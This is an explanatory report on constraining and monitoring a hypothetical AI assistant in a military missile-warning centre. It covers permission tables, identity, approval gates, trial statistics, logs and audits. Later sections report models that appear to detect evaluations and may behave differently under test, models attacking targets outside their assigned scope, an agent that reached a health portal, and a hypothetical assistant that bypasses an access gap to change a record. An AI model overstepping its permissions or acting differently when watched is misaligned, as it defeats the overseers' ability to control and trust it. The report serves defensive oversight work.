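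An assistant that serves several people also needs a check on what each user may read. Suppose the assistant may search the duty logs and two collections of intelligence reports, A and B. Lee may read only the logs and A, so the assistant must not search B for her. Her commander may read the logs, A, B and a third collection, C, but the assistant cannot search C for the commander because its own permissions do not include C. The assistant may read only the resources that both it and the user are permitted to read, written P(assistant) ∩ P(user).

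### Why an instruction is not a permission

An instruction is text that tells a model what to do, such as "do not open personnel files". The model usually complies, but it may misread the instruction, lose track of it in a long task, or follow contrary text in a document it is summarising, which is called prompt injection. The Federation of American Scientists policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* lists prompt injection among the attacks that could distort early-warning analysis or leak secrets. If the server itself blocks the assistant's access to personnel files, the model cannot open them, however it interprets its instructions.

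Training a model to refuse certain requests is more dependable than instructing it to, but it still relies on the model's behaviour. According to *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), "model-only" guardrails are not yet fully equipped for the problems agents create.

A capability is something the model is able to do, whether or not anyone allows it. A model that has learned a database language can write a command that deletes every record, but the command has no effect if the assistant's account has read-only access. Capabilities change when the supplier replaces the model, while the permissions stay the same. Permission to run short analysis scripts may have been harmless for a model that could barely write ten lines of code, but may be far too broad for its successor.

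Instructions are still useful for things that an access rule cannot express, such as "tell the crew when two records conflict", but they are a poor choice where a mistake by the model would do serious harm.

### Standards written for people and ordinary software

NIST's main catalogue of safeguards, or "controls", is SP 800-53. The Pentagon draws on it for all its systems, and its *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) identifies the controls that matter most for AI. For systems in use, these include access enforcement, control of information flows, separation of duties, least privilege, deny-by-default network boundaries and an emergency shutoff.

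The guide mostly lists these controls by title and lets each organisation choose the ones that suit its system. It calls for an authorisation to operate for the "infrastructure layer", meaning the computers and services that host a model, but not for the model itself. Adding a model to an approved system typically requires a security assessment but no new authorisation. This is a good reason to put the limits in the infrastructure, where they stay in place when the model changes.

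Some of the guide has since become compulsory for programmers. MeriTalk reports that, under the Pentagon's September instruction on software, teams that develop proprietary software may use only AI services built to the guide's cybersecurity requirements. The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input", according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Treating an assistant's answers the same way would suit a warning crew, though the instruction does not cover this.

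Standards specifically for agents are unfinished. In February 2026 Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how to limit an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By mid-November the project had published a summary of them and was still collecting comments, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows. (The NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which federal agencies have had to write in place of "AI" since an executive order in September.)

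NIST also plans "overlays", which adapt its catalogue to particular kinds of AI. In early December, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* still listed the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposals, so anyone writing permissions for a military agent today must adapt rules meant for staff and conventional programs.

### A separate identity with few rights

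If the assistant logs in with Sergeant Lee's password, every system it touches records that Lee did the work. It also gets all of her access, including access that has nothing to do with the question. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and rights, linked to the person or system that operates it. In practice, this takes four steps:

1. An administrator registers the assistant and names the unit responsible for it.
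2. An identity service issues it a credential, usually based on a cryptographic key.
3. When Lee asks a question, the assistant's request carries both its own identity and hers.
4. The server that holds the records checks both before it answers.

An administrator can then cut off the assistant without locking Lee out, and investigators can tell which of them opened a file.

The US intelligence community's chief information officer, Douglas Cossa, said in August that the government had no unified identity system for AI agents across agencies. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) describes the emerging requirement as a digital birth certificate and reports that his office planned to start testing identity tools in operational settings in the autumn. The Pentagon is further along in managing access for human staff. DoW CIO's *Automated Workflow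 for System Access* (2026) announces that an automated process is replacing the decades-old paper form people used to request access to mission-critical systems.

Least privilege means giving an identity only the rights its task requires. Cossa sees a conflict here, because an agent may need "everything it needs to be operating independently". A unit can reduce this conflict by reviewing the questions people ask. Suppose the warning centre reviews 1,000 past questions and finds that three collections of records would have answered 970 of them. It can give the assistant access to those three and have a person approve access to anything else. Answering the other 30 questions will take longer, but that is a reasonable trade for keeping dozens of other collections closed.

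The easiest restriction to impose is read-only access, which keeps a program from corrupting records that others rely on. Reading still carries a risk, because an assistant that reads widely can put together facts that are more sensitive in combination than separately. Booth and colleagues ask how to classify such a combined answer and how to tell whether the user may see it, but they do not offer a solution.

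Least privilege works best with zero trust, an approach in which every system checks every request, including those from inside the network. The Pentagon's tailoring guide does not cover zero trust. According to *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025), the Pentagon aims to apply it to all its unclassified and secret networks before the end of fiscal 2027, with guidance for weapon systems still to come.

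### Separate networks and one-way links

The Pentagon runs separate networks for unclassified, secret and top-secret information. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed a classic model for such separation for the US Air Force. Under this model, a program may not read information above its own level or write information to a level below it. The restriction on writing matters more for an AI assistant, because anything it writes to a secret log after reading a top-secret report could reveal part of that report. The simplest safe practice is to give each answer the highest marking of any source the assistant used, even if the sentence the user needs came from an unclassified manual.

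When information has to cross between networks, a controlled gateway can inspect each file and pass only approved types. Where data needs to flow in only one direction, a hardware link called a data diode can guarantee it. A data diode typically has a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other, so no software setting can reverse the flow.

The danger the link prevents depends on its direction. A link into a secret network can let in weather data, for example, without letting secrets out, but a corrupted file can still enter. A link out of the missile-warning system can send copies of its logs to the assistant without giving the assistant a route back. The assistant and the warning system would have the same classification, so protecting the warning system from interference matters more than secrecy.

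The receiver on a one-way link cannot acknowledge what it gets, so the sender does not know whether a file has arrived. If the link breaks at 02:00, the assistant may still be answering from the 02:00 logs at 05:00. Engineers can number the files and send a regular signal so that the receiver can detect gaps, and the crew's screen should show the age of the newest record. Without that display, a crew member who asks about recent false tracks could get an accurate summary of the logs without knowing that they were out of date.

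### Credentials that expire

Programs often prove their right to use a service by presenting a key or token, which is a string of characters. Many of these work for anyone who holds them. NIST warns that people leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that many give broad access and never expire. It favours short-lived credentials that work only for a particular service and require proof that the holder also has a matching secret key.

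A stolen token that lasts a year may be useful for months, while one that lasts ten minutes will have expired before most thieves find it. But short-lived tokens depend on a renewal service that can also fail, perhaps during the same attack the crew is trying to assess. This is a small-scale version of the always/never conflict in nuclear orders. Losing the assistant for an hour is acceptable because the crew can read the logs directly. If a credential controls access to a radar feed, however, designers need a tested backup before they make it expire every ten minutes.

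### Which actions need a person's approval

An approval gate holds an action until a person agrees to it. The system that would carry out the action should enforce the gate, because an agent that is only told to ask first may fail to ask. Each approval should cover one exact action. If Lee approves a search of records from March and the agent widens it to the whole year, the wider search needs a new approval.

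Six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on AI agents in May. CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber agency, introduced it by warning of gaps in accountability and of agents gaining excessive rights. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the recommendations include isolation, strict control of privileges and human approval for high-impact actions.

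Requiring approval for every action can make people less careful about what they approve. Suppose the assistant runs 240 searches in an eight-hour shift and asks permission for each one. Lee then gets a request every two minutes, nearly all of them routine, and soon clicks "allow" without reading. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to the way people who receive repeated login prompts eventually approve one from an attacker. At the conference where Cossa spoke, Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, called human imperfection "a condition that we need to design for" and proposed layered defences and compartmented access to contain the damage from one person's mistake.

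A unit should let its AI agent do routine reading without approval, block the most harmful actions outright, and require a person's approval only for the few in between. NIST mentions the option of a "flight plan", in which a person approves a planned series of steps at the start. This reduces the number of approval prompts but works poorly when later steps depend on what the agent finds.

### The two-person rule and coded locks

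Nuclear forces had to separate possession of a weapon from the authority to use it long before computer security faced a similar problem. In 1960 a congressional delegation visiting Europe found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with one young American sentry as the only safeguard against the allies using them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe.

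These locks, called permissive action links, sit inside the weapon, so troops can store, move and load it without being able to detonate it. Higher command sends the code only with an authorised order. Some versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Crews on Britain's Trident submarines need no code from London to launch. Britain relies instead on requiring several officers to act together.

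The two-person rule applies to access as well as launch. It requires at least two authorised people to be present, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. A second officer who could not spot a false order could help carry it out but could not act as a check. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

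Much of this carries over to software. Engineers should put the lock on the resource it protects, not in the program that makes the request. The log server, for example, should control what the assistant may read. If a code is missing or invalid, the action should stay blocked. SP 800-53 also includes a version of the two-person rule called dual authorisation, under which a system carries out a sensitive command only after two people approve it. SP 800-53 advises organisations to weigh the risk of delay where safety requires an immediate response. The Pentagon's tailoring guide does not include dual authorisation in its list of controls for AI in use, but an organisation can add it.

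It is less clear whether a program can count as the second person. As with the two kinds of warning sensor, a second check adds little if both checks tend to fail together. Two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same bad requests. An AI that drafts an order and an officer who approves it do not count as two people either, because only the officer can recognise that the order is unauthorised and be held responsible for it. A task that needs two people today should still need two people when an AI is added.

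Restricting an assistant through permissions is also harder than restricting one rare act with a coded lock, which either allows the act or blocks it. An assistant makes thousands of small requests, and its most important effect may be a sentence that persuades an officer, which no lock can control.

### Limits of time and area

A weapon's permission has to specify where and for how long it applies. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete each engagement within a time and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If a weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The directive sets no numerical limits on time or area, which is sensible given the range of weapons it covers.

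Suppose a commander sends out a drone with permission to attack radars for 40 minutes inside a square ten kilometres on each side. In the 38th minute, it finds a radar that would take four minutes to reach. The drone has to break off or ask for more time. If jamming has cut its radio link, it has to break off.

The area limit is only as reliable as the drone's navigation. If the drone's position could be off by up to 500 metres, engineers should move each edge of the square inward by 500 metres. The usable area then falls from 100 square kilometres to 81 (9 × 9). A commander who finds that too small can draw a larger square, but has to accept that the drone may attack anywhere inside it.

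The directive doesn't cover the warning-centre assistant, but "stop or ask" is also a good default for it because the crew can work without it. The software that detects launches needs a different default, because if it stopped whenever it encountered something unexpected, the crew could lose its warning just when an attack began.

### The assistant's permission table

The table below shows how the officials and commander who approve the assistant could write its permissions. Like the assistant, the table is invented, but it uses the safeguards described above.

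| Resource | What the assistant may do | Conditions or means of enforcement | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty logs and maintenance records | Read a copy | A named crew member on duty has asked; the copy arrives over a one-way link | End of the shift |
| Intelligence reports | Read | The same crew member may read that collection | The answer is complete, or ten minutes have passed |
| Answers on the crew's screen | Draft | No live alert; the screen shows the sources, their age and their highest marking | End of the shift |
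| Log entries and maintenance requests | Draft | A crew member checks each one and files it under their own name | Unfiled drafts lapse at the end of the shift |
| Live tracks and sensor settings | Never touch | No connection back to the warning system | No exceptions |
| Warning messages and conference calls | Never touch | No connection to those networks | No exceptions |
| Its own permissions and the record of its queries | Never change | Only a separate administrator's account can change them | No exceptions |
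| Other agents and outside networks | Never contact | The network blocks all such traffic | No exceptions |

All of these permissions lapse if the twelve-month authorisation to operate expires or an official withdraws it.

To enforce the condition "no live alert", the warning system can send its alert status over the one-way link, and the screen can switch the assistant off when an alert begins. The assistant should not have to work out from the logs whether an alert is under way. If the status signal stops arriving, the screen should also switch the assistant off, because the link might have failed during an alert.

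### A summary that leaves out a doubt

At 03:12 a radar detects an object that looks like a missile. The duty officer records the track, marks it "low confidence" and notes that the radar is overdue for calibration. Two days later Lee asks the assistant whether that radar has seen anything unusual. The assistant replies that the radar tracked a possible missile at 03:12, but doesn't mention the low confidence or the overdue calibration.

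The assistant has kept to every permission in the table. It read a log it was allowed to read and drafted an answer for someone entitled to see it. Permissions control access and action, but the fault here is in the content. Authorising officials do not vouch for content either. Under the Pentagon's tailoring guide, they should consider performance results but are not responsible for model performance.

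As a partial safeguard, the centre can have officers record their confidence in a fixed field and use ordinary software to copy that field onto the screen next to the answer, without passing it through the model. A crew member would then see "low confidence" even if the summary omitted it. This does not work for the calibration note, which the officer typed as free text. To find out how often the assistant drops such remarks, the centre has to test it on records that contain known doubts.

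### A permitted action with a forbidden effect

The assistant notices that the radar is overdue for calibration and drafts a request for maintenance on Tuesday from 02:00 to 04:00. Lee checks the request, finds it correct and files it. She does not know that another officer has already booked maintenance on the satellite ground station for the same two hours. With the radar and the ground station out of service, the centre loses the two kinds of sensor that normally confirm a warning.

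The table bars the assistant from changing sensor settings, and it has not changed any. Asking the assistant to declare its purpose, an idea that Booth and colleagues raise, would not have helped because its purpose was innocent. Lee's approval did not help either, because she could see only one of the two bookings.

A better safeguard is a rule in the scheduling system that rejects any booking that would take both kinds of sensor out of service at once. It should apply to everyone, because two human officers could make the same mistake without an AI. The rule makes permission depend on the state of the whole warning system, not just on the request. However, somebody has to think of the harmful combination first. To find such combinations, engineers can list the states that must never occur, such as having no working sensor over a likely attack route, and test whether any series of permitted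 actions leads to one. This test can be more complete when the program can take fewer actions.

### An agent that passes work to another agent

Some agent systems create "sub-agents" to handle parts of a task without continuous human involvement, according to TechInformed's coverage of the joint guidance. Suppose the centre relaxes its table to let the assistant contact an agent at a maintenance depot. Lee asks why the radar produced false tracks in March, and the assistant forwards the question. The depot's agent searches its files, including the intelligence collection B, and sends back a summary containing material from B, which Lee is not allowed to read.

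The assistant had permission to ask, and the depot's agent had permission to read B. The breach happened because the depot's system checked only its own agent's rights. To prevent it, the request has to include Lee's identity, and each system has to limit the search to what every person and agent in the chain may read: P(Lee) ∩ P(assistant) ∩ P(depot agent). Rights can then shrink but never grow as work passes along the chain. NIST points to a specification in development, called Transaction Tokens, that would carry this information through such chains.

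Time limits also need to apply at each step down the chain. If the assistant's permission ends at 18:00, anything it starts at the depot should end by then, and withdrawing the assistant's access should stop that work too. Both are difficult if the depot belongs to a different agency whose computers do not recognise the assistant or Lee. Until agencies share an identity system, the ban in the original table is the safer rule, even if Lee has to telephone the depot and ask a person there.

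## Verifying that an AI stays within its permissions

The commander of the hypothetical warning centre now has a permission table, and her engineers assure her that the servers enforce it. Confidence that the assistant stays within the table depends on three separate claims. The first is that the servers refuse any request the table does not allow. The second is that the model does not attempt such requests, even where a flaw in a server would let them through. The third is that someone would notice a violation in time to act on it.

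Six months without a reported violation does not establish that the assistant's barriers work. They may have held against forbidden requests, but the model may also have made no such requests, so the barriers were never tested. Or the model may have crossed them every week without anyone noticing, because nobody read the logs.

| Claim | Before use | During and after use | What makes the evidence out of date |
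|---|---|---|---|
| The barriers work | Attempt every forbidden action; prove the most important software correct | Repeat the attempts on a schedule; trace any crossing to the hole it used | An administrator changes a server, an account or a rule |
| The model does not try to cross | Run trials in which it has the chance | Count refused requests; read samples of the log | The supplier changes the model, or the unit changes its instructions, tools or tasks |
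| Someone would notice | Plant violations and time the response | Protect the logs; compare incident reports with alarms | Staff leave, the workload grows or someone adjusts the alarms |

### What "controllable" asks for

In NSPM-11, the White House requires AI in national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some it was not meant for. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives, comes closest to the claim that the model does not try to cross its barriers.

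Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It adds the power to respond to the claim that someone would notice. It doesn't require barriers, so an assistant that could open any file would still be controllable if staff saw and corrected each violation. That is adequate for a draft maintenance request, which a crew member can delete, but it is no use once leaders have acted on a false warning message or the wrong person has read a secret.

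The definition also sets no time limit. If violations happen *r* times a day and staff take *d* days to notice and another *c* days to stop them, about *r* × (*d* + *c*) violations occur before they are stopped. At ten a day, a crew that notices within an hour and cuts off access twelve minutes later will see perhaps one more violation, while a unit that takes two months will see about 600. Both could call the system controllable, so a commander who wants a meaningful standard should set a limit in minutes and hold drills.

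### Testing and proving the barriers

An engineer can test an access barrier without using the language model. The engineer logs in with the assistant's credentials and runs a script that tries every combination of record collection, action and alert state, then compares each result with the permissions table. With 40 collections, five actions (read, write, delete, forward, change the access rules) and three alert states (no alert, live alert, lost signal), there are 600 combinations, which the script can try in minutes. Conventional access software normally treats identical requests identically, so if every result matches the table, that is strong evidence that the barrier handles those 600 combinations correctly.

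The script will miss any hole that nobody thought to list, such as a forgotten backup of collection B on a server with weaker rules. Organisations hire "red teams" to find such holes by attacking the system as an enemy would. Test results also become outdated when an administrator changes a setting, so the script should run every night.

For a few critical programs, engineers can prove mathematically that the software meets its specification for every possible input. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reports such a proof for the seL4 kernel, the part of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code, and the work took some 20 person-years. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, later put seL4 on an uncrewed helicopter and gave a red team control of one part of the helicopter's computer. The team could not reach the flight controls from there.

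A proof covers only what its specification describes, and it assumes that the hardware works. If an official puts a sergeant on the wrong access list, software that has been proven correct will still let her in.

The same method does not extend to the model. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved safety properties of networks meant to help aircraft avoid collisions, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons, and large language models have billions of weights. A worse difficulty is that nobody knows how to write "stay within the purpose of Lee's question" as a formula. The centre therefore has to rely on trials and statistics to check the model's behaviour.

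### What 3,000 clean trials prove

In a trial, testers give the model a task in which it could overstep its permissions and record whether it tries. Let *p* be the chance that it does. If the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so an assistant that takes 10,000 actions a day could still overstep its permissions ten times a day.

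| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate | Violations this allows at 10,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 900,000 | 0.00033% | 1 a month |
| 11 million | 0.000027% | 1 a year |

Ten thousand actions is a lot for one warning centre but not for a busy headquarters. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran. Preparing each target presumably takes several searches.

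The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero. It means only that a rate above 0.1% would have produced a violation in at least 95% of such tests. A single violation in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%, or 16 violations a day.

The danger from an AI making ten attempts a day to exceed its permissions depends on how reliably the barriers hold, because a working server refuses such attempts. If a barrier fails on one attempt in 1,000, ten attempts a day lead to one success about every 100 days. This calculation assumes that failures are random. A model that looks for another route after each refusal may need far fewer than 1,000 attempts to get through.

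If each trial takes a minute and the centre can run 100 copies of the model side by side, 900,000 trials take just over six days. It is harder to produce 900,000 realistic situations that differ from one another, and the centre can't do that in six days.

### Trials that count for less

Testers usually write a modest number of scenarios and run each one many times. Say the 3,000 trials consist of 60 scenarios with 50 runs each. If the model tends to do the same thing whenever it meets the same scenario, the repeats add little. Survey statisticians have a formula for this:

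effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.2, the 3,000 trials provide as much information as about 278 independent ones, and the upper bound on the violation rate is roughly 1.1%, or 108 violations a day. If *ρ* is 1, they are equivalent to only 60 independent trials, and the bound rises to 5%. A test report that gives the number of runs but not the number of distinct scenarios can therefore be badly misleading.

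The trials also have to resemble the real work. If testers took all 60 scenarios from quiet weeks, the results are weak evidence of how an assistant will handle contradictory records and impatient questions during a regional crisis. Results on one task are also a poor guide to results on another. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark, HalluLens, on which leading models gave invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, and to up to 94% of questions about things that do not exist. Those figures date from 2025 and newer models may do better, but nobody could have worked out the rate for one type of question from the rate for the other.

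Changing a setting can weaken the evidence as much as changing the model. Suppose the centre tests the assistant on tasks of up to five steps, then raises the limit to 50 so that the assistant can compare a year of logs. The weights are the same, but the assistant now meets more refusals per task and has more steps in which to try something else. Adding a search tool or rewording an instruction can also weaken the evidence. The old trials may still be useful after a small change, but someone has to justify relying on them, and run new ones if the justification is weak.

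A harder problem is that the model may recognise the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell records of tests from records of real use. The best models did much better than chance, but not as well as people. If a model behaves more carefully whenever it detects a test, the trials it recognises don't show how it normally behaves. If it recognises 90% of the 3,000 trials, only the other 300 carry information about its normal behaviour, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all of them, the trials provide no information about how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test.

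Testers can make trials harder for a model to recognize by building them from copies of real duty logs, including the misspellings and gaps. They can also hide trials in ordinary work, for instance by placing a fake file called "satellite passwords" where the model might come across it and raising an alarm if the model opens it. Nobody can be sure how often a model recognizes these trials. A model's refusal to open one fake file is better evidence than its passing a hundred obvious tests, but it only shows how the model treated that file.

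### A new model every month

The Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release, and the trials on an old model say little about its successor. Kane and Chaudhry call the traditional approach "test now, deploy forever" and argue that generative models have made it obsolete. (They attribute the one-month deadline to NSPM-11. It comes from the January strategy, and the memorandum asks only for rapid adoption.)

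Suppose the centre replaces its model on the first of every month after 3,000 clean trials. By December it has run 36,000 trials without a violation, which bounds the average violation rate of the twelve models at 3/36,000, or about 0.008%. That is less than one violation a day. But the record could look the same if eleven models were flawless and the one now in use overstepped ten times a day. The centre can bound a single model's violation rate only from that model's own 3,000 trials.

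Evidence builds up faster in use than in pre-release trials. At 10,000 actions a day, a well-monitored assistant takes about seven hours to match the number of actions in its trials. After 30 days and 300,000 actions without a violation, the upper bound on its violation rate falls to 0.001%, or one violation in ten days. When a new model replaces it, the bound returns to ten violations a day. If models are replaced frequently, the crew always works with one that has little evidence from use.

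This calculation holds only if the monitoring catches every violation. If it catches a share *s*, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *s*), so the bound doubles when the monitoring catches half of all violations. If the monitoring catches none, a month without alarms provides no evidence that the AI stayed within its permissions.

Having several suppliers means more models to test. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon went from one authorised supplier of leading models on its most highly classified networks to eight on 1 May. If each supplier releases a model every four months, testers will have 24 new models to check a year, about one a fortnight.

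A new model may also bring fixes, so a sensible compromise is to give it narrower permissions than the old one had and widen them as monitoring shows that it stays within them. This relies on the barriers that enforce those permissions, and a more capable model may find holes that its predecessor missed.

### Logs, alarms and audits

Monitoring starts with a record of what the assistant did. The server that holds the files should write that record, because an assistant that keeps its own log can leave things out. Each entry should identify the assistant, the version of its model, the user, the file, the action, the time and the permission that allowed the action. Without the model version, investigators can't tell which trials are relevant to the case.

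Engineers make tampering with a log detectable by storing in each entry a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. Someone who rewrites entry 500 therefore has to recalculate every later entry to hide the change. If the log server also sends its latest hash every minute to a machine run by a different administrator, the recalculated chain will no longer match the hashes stored there.

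This protects existing entries but does not reveal actions that nobody recorded. To detect those, the centre needs two independent counts. If the file server logged 9,412 reads on Tuesday and the network gateway in front of it logged 9,409, three requests reached the files without going through the gateway.

Software can check each log entry against the permission table as it arrives. Other violations involve actions that are permitted individually but don't fit the purpose of the task, such as reading 300 permitted files to answer a question about one radar. A monitoring program can flag these as unusual, but it will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 daily actions, staff get 100 false alarms a day. If there is one real violation a day and the program catches 95% of them, fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine, and the staff who read them will soon expect every alarm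 to be false.

An auditor who reads entries at random can easily miss rare violations, as testers can. If 10 of 10,000 entries are violations, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including one. An auditor reading 100 entries a day would need about a month to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Units can measure how well they detect violations by planting some. A security team uses the assistant's credentials to copy a forbidden file and times the response. If staff catch all 60 planted violations, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. The recorded times are just as useful, because they supply the *d* and *c* that the definition of controllability leaves out.

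### Tests and incidents in 2026

Public evidence on whether current models stay within scope comes mostly from civilian tests and accidents. On 28 September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported simulation results for two OpenAI models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off, according to The Next Web.

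Testers need few runs to detect behaviour this common. At a rate of 29.2%, nine runs have a better than 95% chance of showing it at least once, and at 6.3% about 46 runs are enough. This holds only if the testers create a situation in which the model has something to gain by overstepping. For the same reason, multiplying 29.2% by 10,000 routine record searches would not give a valid estimate of how often the model would overstep. The newer and more capable model overstepped far more often under these conditions, so an upgrade will not necessarily improve this behaviour.

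Also on 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier. In this case, OpenAI found the problem in testing, before the public had the model. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline runs from public release, so if a supplier found a problem two months after release, military users would already have the model.

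In June 2026, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, one to three months later depending on the exact dates, and the government learned of it in September. At the warning centre, 3,000 clean trials would still allow ten violations a day. At that rate, the same delay would mean 300 to 900 violations before anyone noticed.

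### How far civilian cases apply to closed networks

A classified military network has different barriers from civilian systems, so civilian failures are weak evidence of whether those barriers hold, and only tests on the military network itself can settle the question. An assistant on a network without internet access cannot reach a public health portal, but it can still reach other systems inside the network, and people who trust the network's isolation sometimes leave those systems unsecured.

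Evidence about the model carries over better, because a military version may share most of its training with the commercial one. The military version could still be more or less cautious, and a narrow, familiar task such as searching duty logs might make it more so. The British figures come from models with safeguards off. A military cyber unit may need a model that refuses less often than the public version, so the British test may be the closest public comparison for such a unit. The test is a poor guide to how the warning-centre assistant would behave, but it is a reason to run a similar test on that assistant.

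It is harder to judge from outside whether anyone would notice an AI exceeding its permissions. Military networks have some advantages for detection, including named users, compulsory logging and far less traffic than a public website. But they lack the outsiders who often discover civilian incidents, such as website owners, independent researchers and reporters. The supplier may also be unable to help because it cannot see what military users type, as is the case for Anthropic with Claude Gov. If the centre's own staff miss a violation on a closed network, quite possibly nobody else will ever find it.

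### Who does the checking

That puts most of the burden on the Pentagon's own testers. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the October 2026 review cited earlier for staffing figures, the chief digital and AI office writes guidance, and each service or agency applies it to its own systems and finds the staff to do so. The service or agency that wants a tool is therefore largely responsible for checking it.

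Within the AI office, the Responsible AI Division was meant to build trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring while also easing policy barriers. Its authorised posts included an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). In February, when the division had three people in post, officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that they thought the true number was probably higher. Three people are too few to help the services monitor that many systems well, even though nobody has asked them to do all the monitoring themselves.

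Seven project officials told GAO that they expected continuous monitoring, according to EconoTimes, while three others did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. The seven answers offer limited reassurance because they describe plans, and GAO did not ask for measures such as a detection rate or time to discovery. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth told officials in his January 2026 strategy to move faster, although GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026.

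According to Bot Mutiny's list, GAO's sample of ten services and agencies also left out two commands that matter for nuclear warning: Space Command, which directs the warning crews, and Strategic Command. The sample did include the Space Force.

The Marine Corps replied that tools for responsible AI were not available in the classified environment, where a warning-centre assistant would run. The Air Force complained that suppliers were not transparent about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. A unit in that position can still test the barriers and count refused requests, but it cannot find out whether its scenarios resemble the model's training data, and so whether the model is likely to recognise them.

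The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to deal with the staffing and to give its responsible-AI council a charter, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October. In a 21 September letter quoted by Military Times, Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons had already expressed concern that agencies were putting adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance.

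The department's independent weapons testers have also lost staff. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the buyers would judge whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The office concentrates on large programmes, so it might never have tested an assistant used in one warning centre. The cut matters more for the big targeting and command systems, because a unit's own tests can't replace independent ones.

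NSPM-11 could add some testing capacity. It calls for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security, if Congress provides the money. It also calls for the Secretary, the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence to write standard testing methods. The White House science adviser and the National Cyber Director will review the methods, which officials have to publish only "where appropriate". Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to assurance. This is slightly too strong, because the memorandum does assign the writing of the methods, but it doesn't say who has to run the tests or what happens to a model that fails.

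### Reporting what went wrong

Incident reports make up for some of this, because units can learn from failures in other units that use the same model. In May the House Armed Services Committee included an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme in its defence bill for fiscal 2027. MeriTalk describes a system to report, track, analyse and remedy problems from any stage, including development, testing, procurement and operation. The same part of the bill would create a framework for authorising and deploying AI models faster. The two measures fit together reasonably well, provided the reporting system is running before the faster approvals begin.

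In NSPM-11, AI incident response means dealing with degraded performance, lost data or spilled data, whether the cause is a malfunction or an attack. This definition may not cover an assistant that exceeds its permissions while working perfectly. For example, an assistant might find a gap in its access controls and use it to correct a radar's calibration date. The data would be more accurate and nothing would have leaked, but the assistant would have written to a system it had no permission to change. A reporting programme should therefore count any action outside the permission table as an incident, whether or not harm followed, and should also collect attempts that a barrier stopped.

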